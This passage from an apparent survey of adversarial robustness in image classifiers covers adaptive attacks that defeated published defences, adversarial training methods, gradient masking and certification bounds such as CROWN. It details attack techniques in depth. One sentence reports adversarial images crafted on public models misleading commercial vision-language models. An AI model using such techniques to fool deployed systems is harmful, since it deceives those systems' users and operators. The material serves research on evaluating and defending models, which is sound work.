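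Adaptive attacks became the accepted standard after this, but developers often carried them out badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences published at major conferences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence.

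### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) combined many of these ideas in a defence that at first seemed to work. It reached over 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with no adversarial training and only one pass through the network. Its reported accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-tested the defence in detail in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024).

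The first of the defence's three parts makes several copies of the image at different resolutions. It shrinks each copy, adds random noise, enlarges it to the original size and adds noise again. The released code also shifts the copies and varies their contrast and colour at random. The network receives all the copies together as one input.

Second, the defence takes predictions from several intermediate layers as well as from the final one. A small linear classifier turns each of these intermediate layers' values into a full set of logits. An attacker would then have to cause wrong predictions at many layers at once.

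Third, a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate. Arrange the logits in a table with one row per layer and one column per class. CrossMax then works as follows:

1. From each row, subtract its largest value, so that every layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. From each column, subtract its largest value, so that every class has a score of 0 in at least one layer.
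3. For each class, take the k-th highest value in its column as the final score. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose there are three layers and an attacker has fooled the last one into a very confident "dog":

| Layer | Logits for cat, dog, ship | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C | 2, 20, 1 | −18, 0, −19 | −18, 0, −16 |

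Averaging the logits gives 3.7 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so the fooled layer causes the ensemble to return "dog". With CrossMax and k = 2, the final scores are 0 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and −2 for "ship", so the ensemble still returns "cat".

Another reason to take the defence seriously was an experiment in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and changed it without limit to raise the defence's score for "cat". The result had features of a cat. Such changes look like noise with ordinary networks, and earlier work had found meaningful changes mainly in robust ones. The cat features also suggested that attacks could follow the defence's gradients.

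Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found strong gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes, where gradient descent easily gets stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many random choices removed the largest spikes. The original attack code also failed 40% of the time on a test model built so that an adversarial example always existed.

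They then trained the defence with the released code and attacked it at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, adding one improvement at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
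| … with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two adaptive attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues built a copy of the defence that averaged the layers' logits, attacked the copy, and used the resulting images on the real defence. CrossMax selects values by rank, so for any given input a class's score depends on only a few entries in the table, and the gradient carries no information about the other layers, whereas the gradient of an average includes information from all of them. They further tuned the attack by using up to 100 random draws per step, more steps, and the Carlini and Wagner loss in place of cross-entropy.

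These results come from 100 test images per dataset, so an accuracy of 11% has a standard error of about three percentage points from the choice of images alone. The drop from 62% is much too large to be explained by this error, but the defence may well have kept a little real robustness, since an undefended network usually falls to about 0% at this budget.

In the first version of the re-evaluation, a bug let the attack change images by ten times as much as the defence's threat model allowed. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes accumulated. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the PGD attack's images to disk and checked them with a separate program that ran only the original defence. The figures above come from the corrected version.

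Bugs can also make a defence look robust. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini traced the reported robustness of a defence called Sabre to one faulty line of code.

Zhang and colleagues defeated "Ensemble everything everywhere" by averaging over randomness and replacing a troublesome step, techniques that both date from 2018 or earlier. They blame poor evaluation practice for such overestimates of robustness, and note that AutoAttack alone was not enough. They also warn against treating meaningful-looking gradients as evidence of robustness, because an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had them but was only slightly robust.

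### Purification

Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to clean the input before it reaches a standard classifier. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early versions. Later versions use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. These defences add noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, then use the model to remove the noise.

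These defences are hard to test because they combine randomness with a long chain of calculations. They are also slow, and an attack has to run the defence at every step, often many times. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such defence needs more than an hour to process 100 images on a consumer graphics card.

Nie and colleagues proposed an influential diffusion defence in 2022. A year later, Lee and Kim found a stronger attack on it and proposed an improved version. On ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, their attack left the original defence with 38.71% accuracy and the improved one with 42.15%. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested the improved version only with the attack that had worked on the original, not with one designed for it. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced the improved version's accuracy to about 20%.

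Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a survey of robustness testing, summarises DiffBreak, a 2025 re-evaluation of diffusion purification by Kassis and colleagues. DiffBreak found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion steps incorrectly and had judged each image on a single random run. With both errors corrected, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several runs. Talluri reports that a second group independently reached the same result.

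The number of runs matters because an attacker can try again. Suppose a defence classifies an adversarial image correctly in 80% of its random runs. A test with one run has an 80% chance of counting the image as safe. If the attacker can submit the image ten times, the chance that the defence classifies it correctly every time is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Räber and colleagues studied a faster kind of purification, in which a neural network compresses the image and reconstructs it. Some compression networks are trained to stay as close as possible to the original pixels, and their output often looks blurred. Others are trained to produce realistic images, and they add plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the real detail. A network called CRDR has a setting for realism, so the researchers could compare the two approaches with little else changed. They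 tried several adaptive attacks, including BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor.

Hyperprior, one of the less realistic compressors, masked its gradients so thoroughly that they were useless to white-box PGD. At 8/255 on ImageNet, it kept 78.72% accuracy under PGD, and replacing its gradients with random numbers barely changed that result. Under BPDA with the imitation network, its accuracy was 0.02%.

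CRDR did not fail in this way. White-box PGD with its true gradients was usually the strongest attack or close to it, and high realism consistently gave better results than low realism. Räber and colleagues concluded that realism itself makes a defence hard to attack. Most of their experiments used only ten steps of PGD, however. When they ran longer attacks on 5,000 images, accuracy at 8/255 fell a long way:

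| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Realism still helped after 400 steps, and the gap was wider at the smaller budget of 4/255, where accuracy was 19.22% in the realistic setting and 7.68% in the other. Part of this advantage comes from the realistic setting's higher accuracy on unaltered images (62% against 46%). Accuracy under attack was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, so even the last row is probably above the true robust accuracy. Räber and colleagues found that CRDR made the loss surface much rougher in both settings. This supports their claim that realism does not add to gradient masking, but some masking remains in both.

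They also placed the realistic compressor in front of eleven of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one. Athalye and colleagues had similarly found in 2018 that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

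## Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a network as it learns and trains it on the altered images. Once trained, the network needs no detector, random changes or cleaning step. One version, which attacks with several steps of PGD, has kept nearly all of its reported CIFAR-10 accuracy under stronger attacks, while other versions lost most of theirs.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the loss small on average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as making the worst-case loss small instead:

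$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack each one, using the current weights.
2. Compute how the loss on the attacked images changes with the weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

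Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, supports step 2. If the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at that point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem also assumes a smooth function, and common networks are not smooth. Mądry and colleagues still relied on it, and the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

A small worst-case loss would be a proof of robustness. If the cross-entropy loss at an image stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed change, the correct label always has a probability above one half, so no allowed change can fool the network. But an attack finds only some change δ_att, which may not be the worst:

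$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{att}},\, y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Adversarial training lowers the network's loss on the altered images that the attack finds. This loss can fall because the network has become more robust, or because the attack has become worse at finding damaging changes. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even on the training images. Some methods instead train on a verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a low enough bound does guarantee robustness on those images.

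### Single-step training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014 and trained networks on its output. The attack computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the whole budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

This would give the exact inner maximum if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. It also takes little computation, because each batch needs only one extra gradient.

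The first problem with single-step adversarial training is label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the change, and it makes only a narrow range of changes, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. It may then do better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Mądry and colleagues found that such networks did poorly on ordinary images and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same images as PGD, and single-step training is then reasonable.

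Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used a variant for ImageNet that moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, so it does not need the correct label. Their network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. They expected it to resist transferred attacks too, because multi-step examples rarely transferred between networks.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this network had learned to make the single-step attack fail. They added one small random step before the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same budget of 16/256. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified:

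| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Against the adversarially trained network, a random step followed by a gradient step was more effective than two gradient steps, so the network's gradients at the original image were less useful for choosing the first step than a random direction. Changes computed on a different, undefended network were also more effective than changes computed on the trained network itself, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

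The cause here was that the loss surface curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient pointed in a direction that was useful only for a short distance. The gradients had not vanished, as they had in defensive distillation, and were larger than in the ordinary network, with an average size of 0.17 compared with 0.10. A single step reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the trained network, compared with 19% on the ordinary network.

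Training on the improved attack did not solve the problem at first. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way kept over 90% accuracy under the random-step attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a similar method can work if the random and gradient steps are the right sizes, as a later revision of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* acknowledges.

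Wong and colleagues also described catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD rises for a while during single-step training, then drops to nearly zero within one pass through the training images. Accuracy under the single-step attack stays high, so a developer who monitors only that attack will not notice the drop. Testing a few images with PGD during training reveals it, and the developer can then restore the weights from before the drop.

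### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed training a network on attacks generated by alternating at random between that network and one of several already trained networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken attacks generated from the fixed networks.

Ensemble adversarial training reduced the masking. In two Inception v3 networks trained this way, a single-step attack again achieved 13% and 18% of the loss achieved by an iterative attack, close to the 19% for an ordinary network. But the networks still weren't robust to white-box attacks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports 1.3% accuracy for ensemble adversarial training under white-box attacks of up to ten steps, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training.

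Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only to transferred attacks. Their best network misclassified 20.2% of unaltered images and 27.0% under the worst of the transferred attacks they tried. An ordinary network of the same design misclassified 44.4% in the same test. They also proved a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, but it holds only if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

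The network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the submitted attacks. The eventual winner, a different defence, had the same average, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. According to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), adversarially trained models often learn to mask gradients, but training against several models largely overcomes this.

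Kannan and colleagues soon produced stronger transferred attacks by making adversarial examples on a network trained on multi-step attacks. These examples reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained network from 66.6% to 47.1%. The networks used in the earlier tests had trained on attacks of only one or two steps, or had no adversarial training.

A different attack exploits the fact that defended networks tend to rely on other regions of an image than ordinary networks do. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, therefore looked for changes that work on many shifted copies of the image. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction there are 441 copies, which would make the attack very slow. But a small shift barely alters the gradient, so the attack can compute it once and blur it:

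$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(W * \nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

Here W is a grid of weights that favours small shifts, and * stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The best version of the attack fooled eight defences, including three ensemble-trained networks, 82% of the time on average.

The revised *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that by 2020 the strongest transferred attack had reduced its best network's accuracy to 22%, compared with 73% in the original test. According to the revision, the method still helps, but much less than the first results suggested.

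Later attacks need little access to similar networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) used only one ordinary ResNet-50 and fooled two ensemble-trained networks 75.2% and 72.6% of the time. An older attack using the same ResNet-50 succeeded 43.1% and 42.1% of the time, so most of the difference came from the attack method. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) used four source networks and reports success rates of 92.8% to 98.5% on adversarially trained networks.

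### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues tried to improve multi-step training for ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that an image and its attacked copy belong to the same class, but not that they are more alike than any two images of that class. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty for differences between their logits. For a batch of m images x_i with attacked copies x̃_i, training minimises

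$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i) \right\|_2^2$$

where J is the usual adversarial training loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

At a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% white-box accuracy with logit pairing and 3.9% with multi-step training alone. They used targeted attacks of at most ten steps, each designed to produce one chosen wrong label.

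In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started with the developers' code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen label 98.6% of the time. Attacks that accepted any wrong label reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

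The loss surface around the images was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to succeed. But the network was no more robust, since both it and an ordinary network had roughly 0% accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the training objective used by Kannan and colleagues departs from the min-max objective in two ways. It uses targeted attacks, which lower the loss for one wrong label rather than maximise the loss on the correct one, and it includes the loss on unaltered images.

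Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom's group that the published 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore applies to the public models, and the difference between the two figures does not show the effect of a better attack on a single network.

### Multi-step training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD. The attack starts from a random point and recomputes the gradient at each step, so a small bump in the loss near the original image is less likely to stop it from finding damaging changes. This makes gradient masking harder but does not rule it out.

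Their network first scored 45.8% at 8/255, under 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack, published in 2020, leaves the CIFAR-10 network they released with about 44%. The other versions lost far more between an early test and a later one:

| Training method | Dataset and type of attack | Early accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | ImageNet, white-box | 73.4% | 35.2% |
| Ensemble | ImageNet, transferred | 73.0% | 22% |
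| Logit pairing | ImageNet, white-box, targeted | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Multi-step PGD | CIFAR-10, white-box | 45.8% | about 44% |

Defences of other kinds, such as "Ensemble everything everywhere", collapsed in the same way.

The comparison between training methods is not entirely fair, because only the last row concerns CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues used twice the budget, multi-step training reached just 3.9%. The result for multi-step training has lasted in the sense that the original measurement was nearly right, which does not mean that the measured robustness was high.

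Transferred attacks had already given some reason to trust the CIFAR-10 result. The network kept 64.2% accuracy on PGD examples made with an independently trained copy of it, and 86.0% on those made with an ordinary network. White-box PGD did much more damage than either, as expected when a network's gradients are useful to an attacker. Single-step training had shown the opposite pattern, with transferred attacks doing more damage than white-box ones.

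Multi-step training with seven attack steps per weight update requires about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. To train on ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used 53 graphics processors for about six days. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Larger networks did better under attack, but training them takes even more computation.

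#### The highest scores

Larger networks and more training data have since raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 well above 44%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.7% on unaltered images. They trained a WideResNet-94-16, which has roughly 365 million parameters, on the 50,000 real training images plus synthetic images from a diffusion model. A smaller network from the same project beat the previous record with 20% less training computation.

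Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how accuracy grows with network size, data and computation, and predicted that it will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on attacked images. Some of the changes made the original label wrong or unclear, so 100% may not be a sensible goal when changes of this size are allowed.

Amini and colleagues raised the score to 75.3% later in 2024 with MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the values inside an already trained network. This also blocks the gradients of those variations, so part of the 1.6 percentage point gain could be due to gradient masking. An adaptive attack would test MeanSparse better than AutoAttack alone.

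These gains are on small images with ten classes. Deployed systems are still easy to fool. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD on public image models to mislead commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*).

#### TRADES

Multi-step training can still produce misleading results. TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the difference between the network's probabilities on an image and on its attacked copy. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty:

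$$L(x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Talluri summarises a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found that TRADES sometimes makes a network look more robust than it is. They attributed this to gradient masking, which appeared with certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β. To detect it, they checked whether PGD had stopped where further gradient steps could not raise the loss. To fix it, they suggested adding random noise to the training images. The finding means that a good result with one set of training choices does not carry over to another, though it doesn't discredit every TRADES network.

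### Other norms and other attacks

A network trained against changes bounded in one norm may be easy to fool with changes bounded in another. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of only 2 can turn four pixels from black to white. Training included no such changes.

On MNIST, rounding each pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer, also resists ℓ∞ changes. Most pixels are already close to one of the two, so rounding removes any change of 0.3 to them. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding alone gives about as much robustness as adversarial training. Rounding does not remove a change that takes a pixel past the halfway point.

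Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with ℓ2 attacks, and it kept good accuracy against PGD even at a budget of 4.5. They remarked that changes of this size could confuse a person, which should have made the result suspect. Later tests with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, found much smaller ℓ2 changes that fooled the network. PGD had missed them because of gradient masking.

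*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used an attack that keeps the total change across all pixels small. The attack could change single pixels by more than 0.3, and it found adversarial examples that still looked close to the originals. These examples don't refute the claim about ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, because they lie outside that threat model.

Models look much less robust when tested against many attacks than against one. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved. Worst-case accuracy depends on which attacks and strengths the benchmark includes, and adding more can lower it but not raise it. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models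 across several norms, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 percentage points.

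## Bounds from interval and linear relaxations

An attack tests one altered image at a time. A verifier can instead propagate the whole set of allowed images through the network and bound every value the network computes, including the margin.

Most networks that researchers verify this way alternate two operations. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces each negative sum with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so a sum s becomes ReLU(s) = max(0, s). A weighted sum together with its ReLU is a neuron.

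A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad m = c - h_1 - h_2$$

Each input can take any value from −1 to 1, as if an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 were changing two pixels that start at 0. The margin m stays positive if h1 + h2 always stays below the constant c.

The largest value of h1 + h2 is 2. When both neurons are active, x2 cancels and the sum is 2x1, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the other is zero, so the sum is again at most 2. The input is therefore robust for any c above 2, and a verifier has to prove this without trying every input.

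### Intervals

Interval bound propagation gives every value a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and calculates these limits layer by layer. For a weighted sum s with weights w_i and constant b, they are

$$l_s = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i u_i + b, \qquad u_s = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i l_i + b$$

The lower limit of a weighted sum is computed from each input's lower limit where the weight is positive and its upper limit where the weight is negative. The upper limit is computed from the opposite choices. Applying the ReLU to the sum's limits, l_s and u_s, gives max(0, l_s) and max(0, u_s).

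In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2, so h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 2. Their sum is at most 4, so the margin is at least c − 4. With c = 3.5 this lower bound is −0.5, so interval bounds fail to certify the input, although the true minimum margin is 1.5.

The range for each neuron is exact. The error comes from adding the ranges, because h1 reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1 and h2 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, so no single input makes both equal 2.

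Computing interval bounds takes only a few times as much computation as classifying the image once. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) notes that the bounds can be quite weak on general networks, but training can make them tight.

### Linear bounds and CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that bounds each neuron's value with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. This keeps track of which inputs each neuron depends on.

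The method first needs a range from l to u for the sum s that enters each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns s unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns zero. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN places its output h between two straight lines:

$$a\,s \ \le\ h\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(s-l), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, l and u. Any slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, made the two lines parallel. CROWN sets a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

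CROWN then works backwards from the margin to the pixels:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable neuron with one of its lines. For a lower limit on the margin, use the lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
3. Replace each s with its own weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and collect the terms.
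4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only pixels remain.

The result is a linear function A·x + d that never exceeds the margin for any allowed image. Its smallest value within an ℓ∞ budget of ε around the original image x_0 has a simple formula:

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (A\cdot x + d) = A\cdot x_0 + d - \varepsilon\sum_i |A_i|$$

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so each upper line is s/2 + 1. Both neurons have a weight of −1 in the margin, so CROWN uses the upper lines:

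$$m \ \ge\ c - \left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1\right) - \left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\right) = c - 2 - x_1 \ \ge\ c-3$$

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals, so linear bounds limit h1 + h2 to 3 instead of 4. With c = 3.5 the margin is at least 0.5, which certifies the input. With c = 2.5 the lower bound on the margin is −0.5, so linear bounds also fail to certify the input, although the true minimum margin is 0.5.

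In a deeper network, CROWN must find the ranges l and u by running the same backward calculation for every neuron, starting with the first layer. The computation grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Zhang and colleagues still processed a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as the sigmoid, by using tangents and chords as the two lines.

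On larger networks, CROWN certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's but took about twice as long. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ∞ radius against a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The larger radius is less than half a brightness step on the 255-step pixel scale, and about one-nineteenth of the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

### The dual bound

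Wong and Kolter developed a closely related bound in 2018. For each unstable neuron, it requires h to be at least 0, at least s, and no higher than the upper line, which confines (s, h) to a triangle. Finding the smallest margin that satisfies all these limits is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem.

Every linear programme has a dual problem, which is to find the weighted combination of the limits that proves the tightest bound. In the example, adding the two upper lines and the limit x1 ≤ 1, each with a weight of 1, proves that h1 + h2 is at most 3. Other valid weights might give a looser bound, but it would still be correct. A verifier can therefore save time by choosing reasonable weights without solving the whole problem, and Wong and Kolter set them in a single backward pass.

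Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this pass and CROWN's are the same calculation if both use the same slopes for the lower lines.

In the example, solving the linear programme exactly gives no better limit than 3, because the triangles allow both neurons to be 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where each actually equals 1.

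### The semidefinite bound

In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a different relaxation, which uses products of values as well as single values. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h² = hs exactly describe a ReLU with input s and output h. The constraint that x lies between −1 and 1 becomes x² ≤ 1.

The problem is still hard in this form. The relaxation replaces every number with a vector and every product with a dot product, and a fixed unit vector **e** stands for the number 1. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line. Allowing other directions cannot lower the maximum of h1 + h2, so the relaxed maximum is a valid upper limit. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite programme, which standard software can solve.

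In the example, the condition h² = hs puts each vector **h** on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **s**. Its component along **e** is then at most half of **s**·**e** + |**s**|. For the two neurons together this gives

$$h_1+h_2 \ \le\ \mathbf{x}_1\cdot\mathbf{e} + \frac{|\mathbf{s}_1|+|\mathbf{s}_2|}{2} \ \le\ 1+\sqrt{2} \ \approx\ 2.41$$

The last step holds because the squared lengths of **s**1 = **x**1 + **x**2 and **s**2 = **x**1 − **x**2 add up to at most 4. With c = 2.5, the margin is at least 0.09, so the semidefinite bound certifies an input that linear bounds could not.

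The programme takes much more computation because it uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of values. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden neurons, the matrix has 1,285 rows and columns, or about 1.65 million entries. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of five and a half hours per image for an MNIST network of this size.

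Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can give a tighter bound than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron. Adding the triangle constraints to the semidefinite programme makes it at least as tight as either method alone.

### Why depth makes the bounds looser

Suppose the example network has another neuron, g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2). Since h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, g is always zero. Linear bounds show only that h1 + h2 − 2 is at most 1, so a verifier using them must treat g as unstable and allow values up to 1. Interval bounds allow values up to 2. Either overestimate widens the computed range of every later neuron that depends on g.

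Salman and colleagues list this build-up from layer to layer as one of three sources of looseness. The second is that each unstable neuron adds its own error, and deeper networks usually have more unstable neurons. The third is that these methods calculate each neuron's range separately, so they may allow combinations of values that no input can produce.

Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this account. CROWN's average ℓ∞ radius was 0.026 for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.010 for one with four. The deeper network may also have been less robust, so loose bounds may not explain the whole difference.

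### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes or dual weights can improve a linear bound only up to a limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. They studied all methods that relax each ReLU separately, using only a range for its input. A convex relaxation replaces the possible values with a larger set that has no holes or dents, which makes the minimum easy to find. For a single ReLU, the smallest such set is the triangle, so no method of this kind can give a better bound than the triangles do. Salman and colleagues also proved that taking the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem leads to the same limit.

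In the example the barrier is 3, so no method of this kind can certify the input with c = 2.5.

To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, the researchers solved the linear programmes exactly for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first three result columns are certified accuracies, and the last is attacked accuracy.

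| Training | ε | Wong and Kolter's bound | Best possible with triangles | Exact solver with a time limit | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver certified 65.6% of the test images, compared with 38.4% for the triangle relaxation. At least 27% of the images were therefore robust but could not be certified by the relaxation. The true share could be higher, because the solver ran out of time on some images.

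The barrier had little effect on the network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. The exact solver finished on every image, establishing a robust accuracy of 85.6%, and the triangle relaxation certified 82.8%, a gap of 2.8 percentage points.

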